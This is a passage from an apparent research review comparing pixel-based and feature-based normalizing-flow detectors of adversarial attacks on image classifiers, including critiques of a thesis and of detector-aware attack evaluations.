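The 73.5% on Synset looks like an anomaly. The pixel flow does not use the classifier, and FGSM shifts nearly every pixel value by 0.1 whichever classifier it attacks. For the other five classifiers, the pixel flow detected FGSM images on Synset with an AUROC of at least 99.7%. Without this comparison, the Synset averages are 98.8% for the pixel flow and 98.3% for the joint flow, which reverses their order.

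In 35 of the 72 comparisons, the flows are less than one percentage point apart, and Gasimov reports no repeated training runs that would show how much of these differences is due to chance. Of the remaining 37, the joint flow leads in 24 and the pixel flow in 13.

Some of the attacked images may not have been adversarial. On LISA, ResNet18 still classified 70.8% of images correctly under FGSM and 29.6% under PGD, but only 0.7% under APGD. Gasimov does not say whether the detection tests left out the failed attacks. Against APGD, which succeeded most often, each flow has the higher AUROC in 12 of 24 comparisons.

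The thesis also includes a density model of features alone, the Mahalanobis baseline, which uses a Gaussian rather than a flow. Its AUROC was lower than the pixel flow's in 65 of 72 comparisons and lower than the joint flow's in 62. On DFG with ResNet18 and APGD, however, it reached 88.0%, about eight points above the pixel flow. Since a Gaussian can fit features poorly, these results are only indirect evidence of how a feature flow would have done.

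### What the added features can contribute

In theory, the extra channels should change nothing. For discrete values p(x, h) equals p(x), so a perfect joint model would give every image the same score as a perfect pixel model. The product rule shows where two imperfect models can differ:

log p(x, h) = log p(x) + log p(h | x)

The last term is zero for a perfect model. For a fitted flow, it depends on how well the flow predicts the features from the pixels. A flow that has learned this relationship only on clean images may predict the features of attacked images badly, which lowers those images' scores. The features may also act as ready-made edge and texture filters that make noise easier for the flow to detect.

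Either effect is plausible for a first convolutional layer, which responds to edges, colours and textures in small patches. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) compares feature maps taken after an early block of a ResNet-18 for a clean handwritten 3 and a PGD version at ε = 0.2. The attacked digit's feature map is clearly noisier.

First-layer features mostly describe fine detail, so the joint flow's advantage on DFG only weakly supports the usual argument for modelling features. The result suggests that a few dozen filters can help a flow detect pixel noise.

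### Detection falls with depth

Gasimov also trained joint flows on features from the middle and the last convolutional block. For all six classifiers and all four datasets, AUROC fell as the features came from deeper in the network. Gasimov attributes this to adversarial examples mimicking the wrong class's features.

Mimicry explains why log p(h) might be normal, but the joint flow scores the image and its features together. If an attack makes a stop sign produce the features of a speed limit sign, the image and the features may each look normal, but the combination never occurs in clean data, so a well-fitted joint flow should give it a low density. Gasimov's explanation therefore holds only if the flow also failed to learn which features go with which images.

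Three other things changed along with depth, and each could have made detection worse.

Adding feature channels increases the number of dimensions. A 32×32 image with 64 feature channels has 67 × 1,024 = 68,608 values, and one with 512 has 527,360. Under a standard Gaussian, the log-density of ordinary inputs has a standard deviation of 185 or 513 nats respectively, compared with 39 for the image alone. This wider spread should matter little at Gasimov's perturbation budget. In the earlier Gaussian example, a dense shift of 0.1 per pixel lowered the log-density by 2,000 nats, which is still almost four standard deviations with 512 channels.

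The amount of interpolation also grew. Suppose the last block outputs 512 channels of 4×4 values, or 8,192 numbers in total. Enlarging each channel to 32×32 turns every number into roughly 64 nearly identical ones. If the flow treats these copies as independent, it counts the ordinary variation of each feature 64 times, and the standard deviation of the log-density becomes 64 × √(8,192/2) = 4,096 nats. The 2,000 nats lost in the pixels are only half a standard deviation, so if the features look normal, the AUROC is 63.5%.

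If the flow instead learns that these values are copies, its density becomes degenerate, as described earlier. The interpolated values follow exactly from their neighbours in attacked images too, so this part of the score contains no evidence of an attack.

Training also became harder because memory limits often forced Gasimov to process only four or eight images at a time. Adding up gradients over several batches has the effect of a larger batch for the weight updates, but Glow still sets its initial scales and shifts from the first small batch. The thesis does not compare how well flows at different depths fit held-out clean images.

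Mimicry may still be part of the cause, since some attacks were also harder to detect in later layers in other experiments that used neither interpolation nor a flow.

### Other tests of pixels and features on the same attacks

The closest parallel, *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021), uses a detector trained on attacked images. It computes the Fourier transform of either the image or the feature maps of a VGG-16, an older convolutional classifier. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). *SpectralDefense* then trains a separate logistic regression for each attack to distinguish clean from attacked inputs.

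They kept only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. FGSM, BIM and PGD had an L∞ budget of 0.03. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Attack | Image, magnitude | Feature maps, magnitude | Feature maps, phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7 | 100 | 99.9 |
| BIM | 97.8 | 100 | 99.9 |
| PGD | 97.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| DeepFool | 60.6 | 80.3 | 92.2 |
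| Carlini-Wagner | 56.1 | 77.7 | 93.3 |

Pixels alone were nearly enough to detect the three attacks that use the whole budget, which is the kind Gasimov tested. For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which look for small changes, detection on pixels was close to guessing, and using features made it much better. A comparison limited to FGSM, PGD and APGD therefore leaves out the attacks for which features are likely to matter most.

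The effect of depth also differed between attacks. For DeepFool, the AUROC rose from 62.1% at the start of the VGG-16 to 94.8% in its last layers, while for BIM it stayed between 97.5% and 99.7%. The input that gave 62.1% combined the image with the first layer's features, much like Gasimov's joint input, and was hardly better than the image alone.

Combining more layers did not always help either. For DeepFool, the magnitudes from six layers spread through the network gave 80.3%, compared with 94.8% from the last layers alone. Extra inputs can therefore weaken a detector even when some of them contain strong evidence. This supports the view that Gasimov's joint flows performed worse partly because their input was large.

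In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of attacks built around APGD. They varied the budget and reported the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. If half of the test images are attacked, a detector that flags everything scores 66.7%.

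| Budget | CIFAR-10, image | CIFAR-10, feature maps | ImageNet, image | ImageNet, feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 98.2 | 99.0 | 87.1 | 96.7 |
| 4/255 | 93.8 | 96.4 | 77.4 | 94.1 |
| 2/255 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 60.2 | 82.3 |
| 1/255 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 53.4 | 67.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the image and the feature maps gave similar results for most perturbation budgets, though the image did better at 1/255. On ImageNet, the feature maps were clearly better, and their lead grew from about 10 points at 8/255 to 22 at 2/255. The ImageNet tests used a random forest for the image and a logistic regression for the feature maps, so the choice of input may not explain the whole gap. Even so, results at a budget of 0.1 may not carry over to attacks several times weaker.

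Lorenz and colleagues found that detection of APGD on CIFAR-10 got worse with depth. Detectors on single layers scored 93% to 96% in the first five layers they tested and 68% to 78% in the eight later ones. The later layers had shorter vectors than most of the early ones, and the method uses no interpolation or density model, so the fall must have another cause, such as mimicry or the loss of fine noise in later layers. The same causes could affect Gasimov's flows.

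The best layer seems to depend on the attack. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues trained a small detector network on the activations of a CIFAR-10 ResNet at several positions. They chose a middle position for most attacks but a later one for DeepFool. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites this dependence as a limitation, since a defender may need several detectors.

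All three experiments trained on attacked images, so they show which inputs contain usable evidence of an attack, but not whether a density model fitted to clean data would find it. Gasimov's thesis appears to be the only published work that fits the same type of flow with and without features and tests both against the same attacks.

### The cost of the joint flow

For ResNet18 on LISA, the classifier alone took 0.62 milliseconds per image. Adding the pixel flow raised the total to 0.92 ms, and adding the joint flow instead raised it to 10.98 ms. For CNN-STN, which has 100 feature channels, the total was 0.68 ms with the pixel flow and 22.15 ms with the joint flow.

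Gasimov concludes that the joint flow is too slow for real-time use. A camera that takes 60 pictures per second leaves 16.7 ms for each, and on the powerful graphics cards used in the experiments, the joint flow did stay below that with every classifier except CNN-STN. But a car's computer may be slower and may have to check several signs in one picture.

The joint flow needed about 152 million operations for 35 channels and 292 million for 67, so the number of operations grew roughly in proportion to the number of channels. The thesis argues that it grows with the square of the number of channels. Quadratic growth would matter more in the last layers, which have hundreds of channels.

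Most of this computing time comes from enlarging the features to the size of the image. A flow on a pooled vector of 512 features would process a sixth as many numbers as a flow on a 32×32 colour image, so these timings do not show that feature flows are slower in general.

### What a fair test would look like

The thesis does not settle whether to model pixels or features, mainly because it includes no flow on features alone. Its perturbation budget of 0.1 is also about three times the common 8/255, and in the earlier Gaussian example the larger budget lowered the pixel log-likelihood about ten times as much as the smaller one. Gasimov acknowledges that the experiments do not cover attackers who know about the flow or physical attacks such as stickers on a sign.

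Gasimov suggests a conditional flow as the next step. It would model only the image and use the features to compute the scales and shifts in the coupling layers, which avoids the large stack of channels. However, such a flow estimates log p(x | h), which for a perfect model equals log p(x) − log p(h). An image with rare features would therefore get a higher score than under a pixel flow and look more normal. To use the features as evidence, the designer would have to add a separate estimate of log p(h).

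A test that settles the question would need the following:

- Separate flows on pixels and on pooled features from several depths, all trained on the same clean images. A Gaussian on each input would show whether the flow itself adds anything. To combine pixels and features, the tester can convert each flow's score to a p-value, as Bhuyan did for several encoders, instead of stacking the inputs.
- Features from the attacked classifier and from a separate encoder trained on the same images. This would separate the effect of attacking the monitored network from the effect of modelling features.
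- APGD at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, together with Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and boundary attacks. The test should keep only attacks that change a correct label to a wrong one.
- A control with random noise as large as each perturbation, like the one Song and colleagues used. A detector that flags the control as often as the attack is responding to noise in general.
- Several training runs for each flow, with the log-likelihood of held-out clean images for each. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, an AUROC of 95% has a standard error of about half a point from sampling alone, so many of the differences in the thesis would be too small to interpret.
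- The share of attacks missed at a 5% false-alarm rate, with a threshold set on clean images only.

Two further measurements would test the mimicry explanation. The first compares log p(h) for attacked images with log p(h) for clean images of the class the classifier assigns to the attacked ones. If mimicry is the cause, the two distributions should become more similar in deeper layers. The second uses the joint flow to score a clean image of one class paired with the features of a clean image from another. If the flow gives these mismatched pairs densities typical of matched pairs, it has not learned which features belong to which images, and its failure on deep features is at least partly due to poor fit.

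## Tests in which the attacker knows about the detector

Almost all the detection rates so far come from detector-unaware attacks. Such an attack looks for any image that the classifier gets wrong, so its detection rate only measures how often the detector flags the images this search tends to find. An attacker who knows about the detector can keep searching until an image passes the detector as well. If a photograph has a million adversarial versions within the budget and the detector flags 99.9% of them, the attacker needs to find only one of the thousand that pass.

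Flows and the networks that compute features are differentiable, so an attacker who knows about the detector can also calculate which small changes make an image look more normal to it. Dolatabadi and colleagues reported that feature-based detectors, including the residual flow, were worse at detecting attacks designed to stay close to the distribution of clean data.

### Carlini and Wagner's re-tests

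Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first does not know that a detector exists. The second knows the detector's type and how the designer trained it, but not its parameters. The third also knows the parameters, and could evade all ten detectors.

One of the ten was Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector, which had already failed on CIFAR-10 against uninformed attackers. On MNIST, an informed attacker could evade it by making larger changes. The average L2 change rose by 86%, from 2.05 without the detector to 3.81 with it, which is large enough for people to start noticing. The attacker did not need access to the defender's detector. When the defender estimated the density from 95% of the training images and the attacker used only the other 5%, the attack still succeeded with changes of the same size.

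Another of the ten detectors compares a group of images with clean ones, much like *InFlow*'s batch test. It failed even against attackers who did not know about it, and could not distinguish 100 attacked MNIST images or 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. *InFlow* compares encoder features, which may make the difference easier to detect.

A detector based on the principal components of the pixels worked on MNIST because the border pixels of clean digits are almost always exactly zero, and the attack made them slightly positive. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the detector found no difference between clean and adversarial images. A pixel flow trained on MNIST could benefit from the same quirk, since a density model heavily penalises any change to a nearly constant pixel.

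### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector that checks whether a network's layers are consistent with one another. One part predicts the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer and measures the error. The other applies slight transformations to the image and compares the change in the output with the change in the features. Like a feature flow, the detector learns only from clean images, though it is not a density model. On CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 99.99% on AutoAttack when the attacker did not know about the detector.

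The measure reported for informed attackers is robust accuracy. This is the share of images, among those the classifier labels correctly before the attack, for which the attacker fails to get a wrong label past the detector. If the attack always fools the classifier, a detector that rejects 5% of images at random scores 5%. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. DLA and SPAM are older detectors that learn from attacked images.

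| Detector | What it examines | L∞ budget 0.01 | L∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Consistency between layers | 75.4 | 33.7 |
| BEYOND | Labels and encoder features of altered copies | 88.4 | 13.8 |
| DLA | Activations of the classifier | 62.6 | 0 |
| SPAM | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 1.2 | 0 |

A second informed attack reduced the robust accuracy of Yun and colleagues' own detector at 8/255 from 33.7% to between 20.7% and 23.4%. Robust accuracy measured with any one attack is only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack may lower it further.

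The same detector reached about 93% when Yun and colleagues combined it with an adversarially trained classifier, meaning one trained to label attacked images correctly. Much of that gain comes from the classifier. The same change of classifier raised BEYOND's robust accuracy from 19.5% to 93.2% at a false-alarm rate of 25%.

The Mahalanobis detector did worse against an unusual attack in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026). The attack altered CIFAR-10 images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, while the classifier still gave the original label with full confidence. Five volunteers recognised only 9% of images changed by an L2 distance of 12. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flagged all such images when the attacker did not know about it, and none when the attacker did. The informed attack succeeded as often as the uninformed one, with changes of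 the same size.

These images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, since the label stays correct. The attacker does not have to move the features into another class, which may make it easier to keep them looking normal. But the images are extremely unusual, so a density model should flag them. The result shows that an attacker can make their features look ordinary to a Gaussian model.

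The closest recent evidence for flows comes from using them to repair attacked images. Collaert and colleagues found that robustness fell sharply when the attacker had full knowledge, as it did for every rival method they tested. They did not run the informed attack against their detection score. They consider uninformed attackers more realistic, since a deployed model's weights are often public and attackers usually interact with the whole system very little. That may be true of many attackers today, but it doesn't show how well the detector would withstand an informed one.

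No published test appears to give an attacker full knowledge of a flow fitted to features.

### Requirements of a detector-aware test

A detector can pass a test in which the attacker knows about it because the attack is weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen published defences, including some detectors. Almost all of the designers had already run tests in which the attacker knew about the defence, but Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen using existing techniques. The designers had often reused an attack written for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

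*GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors between networks, makes a detector-aware attack its final test. For such a test to be convincing, it should meet several conditions:

- The attacker knows the classifier, the encoder, the flow and the threshold. If the detector withstands this attacker, it also withstands anyone who knows less.
- The tester designs attacks for this particular detector and tries several. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences. An attack that fails for technical reasons proves nothing, as when vanishing gradients left Song and colleagues' images unchanged.
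- An attack counts as successful only if the classifier gives a wrong label and the detector accepts the image. The tester reports this rate together with the false-alarm rate, and Carlini and Wagner recommend including results at 1% false alarms.
- The threshold comes from clean images that the designer did not use to fit the detector. One of Borji's detectors appeared to resist informed attacks only because its threshold came from the fitting data. On new clean images, its false-alarm rate was 77%.
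- If the designer adds a detector to an adversarially trained classifier, the tester also attacks that classifier alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training without the extra defence.
- The budgets include one at which the attacker is certain to win.

The last condition checks the attack itself. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives the example of a detector that missed at most 5% of informed attacks on MNIST at an L2 distance of 8.9, which is much further than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed to change an image that much can usually submit a genuine picture of a different digit, which no density model should flag, so the attack in that test must have been far too weak.

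An attacker who wanted to disrupt a system could also make its density detector reject harmless images, a weakness that tests of missed attacks do not measure. In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) altered clean CIFAR-10 images so that Glow assigned them low likelihood. Changing each pixel value by at most one brightness step raised the average negative log-likelihood from 3.4 to 6.3 bits per dimension, which is a drop of about 6,200 nats in log-likelihood per image.

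### DAAIN's secret sampling pattern

DAAIN trains its flow on a selection of a segmentation network's activations and tries to limit the attacker's knowledge by keeping that selection secret. Von Baußnern and colleagues call the selection the sampling key. They argue that an attacker who has neither the key nor the detector can't calculate how a change to the image affects the detector's score, even with full access to the segmentation network.

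The DAAIN paper did not test this argument. Its attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and DAAIN barely detected some of them, so an attacker using those would have gained little from knowing the key. The argument also depends on three assumptions.

The key and the detector must stay secret. The designer draws the key once for each network and uses it for every image. If a manufacturer installs the same detector in every car, anyone who extracts it from one car can prepare attacks on all the others. The manufacturer would then have to draw a new key and train a new flow.

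Second, the attacker must not be able to build a good enough substitute for the detector. Earlier results cast doubt on this. Carlini and Wagner's attacker needed only 5% of the training data to imitate a kernel density, and Borji's attack also evaded a second Mahalanobis detector fitted on separate data. In both cases the substitute modelled the same features as the real detector, whereas DAAIN's attacker would not know which features to model. But an image whose activations look normal throughout the network should pass the detector whatever the key is.

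Third, the attacker must not learn much from the system's responses. If the system visibly reacts when it rejects an image, the attacker can submit many images and see which ones pass, and the boundary attack already works using only a model's decisions.

If a detector is robust, no image within the perturbation budget fools both it and the classifier. A secret key doesn't remove such images but makes them harder to find, which can still be worthwhile. Cryptographers, who also rely on secret keys, assume that the attacker knows everything else, and they estimate how much work it takes to find the key or do without it. A designer could do something similar for DAAIN by training many detectors with different keys, giving the attacker all but one, and measuring how often the attacks get past the remaining detector.

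### What robust detection implies for classification

Tramèr proves that detecting an attacked image and labelling it correctly are equally hard if we ignore computing time and allow a factor of two in distance. A detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

Robust detection at distance ε means two things here. The system accepts the clean image and labels it correctly, and for every image within ε of it, the system either gives the correct label or rejects the image. The new classifier works as follows:

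1. Run the system on the input. If it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a cat by ε/2, and the system rejects the result. The search covers every image within ε/2 of the altered picture, which includes the original picture, so it finds at least one accepted image. Every image in the search is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, so the system labels it "cat" or rejects it, and the search can't return a wrong label. The same reasoning explains why an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

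Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it.

The new classifier has to search for an image that the detector accepts, and for a neural network this can be an intractable optimisation problem. A robust detector could therefore exist without giving anyone a robust classifier they could run in practice. Tramèr's response, which rests on experience and is not part of the proof, is that robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data rather than of computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and falls short only on new ones. The construction needs no extra training data, so a strong detector would still imply a surprisingly good classifier.

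The theorem can be used to check a detector's claimed robustness. Robust accuracy with detection is at least 100% minus the sum of the false-alarm rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's error rate on clean images. If each of these is 5% at a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy with detection is at least 85%, and the theorem implies that a classifier with the same robust accuracy exists at 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%.

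Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers better than any known at the time. The table gives three of the results for CIFAR-10, in per cent. Tramèr and colleagues also circumvented 13 defences, including the generative classifiers of Li and colleagues.

| Detector | Budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
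|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues, kernel density | L2, 2.7 | 43 | 36 |
| Lee and colleagues, Mahalanobis | L∞, 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| Li and colleagues, generative classifiers | L∞, 26/255 | 80 | 44 |

Most of the 14 designers had tested only fixed attacks, so their detectors probably fail against attackers who know about them. Results for certified defences, whose designers prove their robustness mathematically, fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier has 39% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector has 37% at up to 8/255.

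The theorem applies to flows on pixels and to flows on features, because it measures distance between images and treats the rest of the system as a black box. In Gasimov's thesis, many AUROCs were above 98% at an L∞ budget of 0.1. If such results held against every possible attack, they would imply a highly robust classifier at a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's table reached 44% at that budget. Traffic signs may be easier to classify than CIFAR-10 photographs, but the gap is a good reason to expect informed attacks to succeed.

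Yun and colleagues' 93% with an adversarially trained classifier counts only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, so it is less surprising than it looks. If those are 85% of clean images, and the detector wrongly rejects another 5% of all images, the system's robust accuracy at 4/255 would be about 74%, below the known 79%.

A detector that uses an encoder trained on millions of outside images should be compared with a robust classifier trained on the same images, because the argument is about data. The theorem does not cover stickers on a sign, because the usual measure of their size is not a true distance.

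### Whether pixels or features are harder to satisfy together with the classifier

An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool the classifier and also get the flow to score the image as normal. These goals can coincide when the flow models last-layer features, according to the mimicry objection. When the flow models raw pixels, they may be largely unrelated, which makes the attack harder but not impossible.

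The few direct comparisons suggest that detectors are harder to evade when they use features instead of raw images. Carlini and Wagner evaded both kinds on CIFAR-10. A detector network that examines the image increased the change the attacker needed to make by less than 5%, while one that examines the classifier's inner activations increased it by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. Both changes remained invisible. In Yun and colleagues' table, DLA, which uses activations, did far better than SPAM, which uses pixels, at the smaller budget, but both failed completely at the larger one. All these detectors were trained on attacked images, so the comparisons provide little evidence about density models.

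The evidence on density models is harder to compare. On MNIST, the kernel density detector, which models features, forced attackers to make 86% larger changes to the images. One informed attack on Fetaya and colleagues' pixel flow always succeeded on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST, so the result depended more on the dataset than on any general property of modelling pixels.

Pope and colleagues show that an attacker can easily raise an image's pixel likelihood when there is no classifier to fool. They changed each pixel value of a pure noise image by at most eight brightness steps. This lowered its score under Glow from 11 to 4.2 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, which is not far above the 3.4 of clean CIFAR-10 images. Training the flow on both clean and altered images made its likelihoods much steadier. But this also makes the flow respond less to adversarial noise, so it could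 miss more attacks by people who don't know about the detector.

Yun and colleagues measured the conflict between the two goals on 1,000 successful PGD images. They compared the direction that most increases the classifier's loss with the direction that most reduces the error in predicting earlier layers from the last one. The median cosine between the directions was −0.76, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images. At the median cosine, a step halfway between the two directions has 35% of the full effect on each goal, compared with 71% for perpendicular directions. The informed attack still succeeded on more than three quarters of the images at 8/255.

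This conflict involves consistency between layers, not the density of any one layer's features. It supports the earlier suggestion that a detector should check whether early and late features belong together. Nobody appears to have made the same measurement for a flow on pixels or on features. That measurement would require only the gradients of the classifier's loss and of each flow's log-likelihood on the same attacked images.
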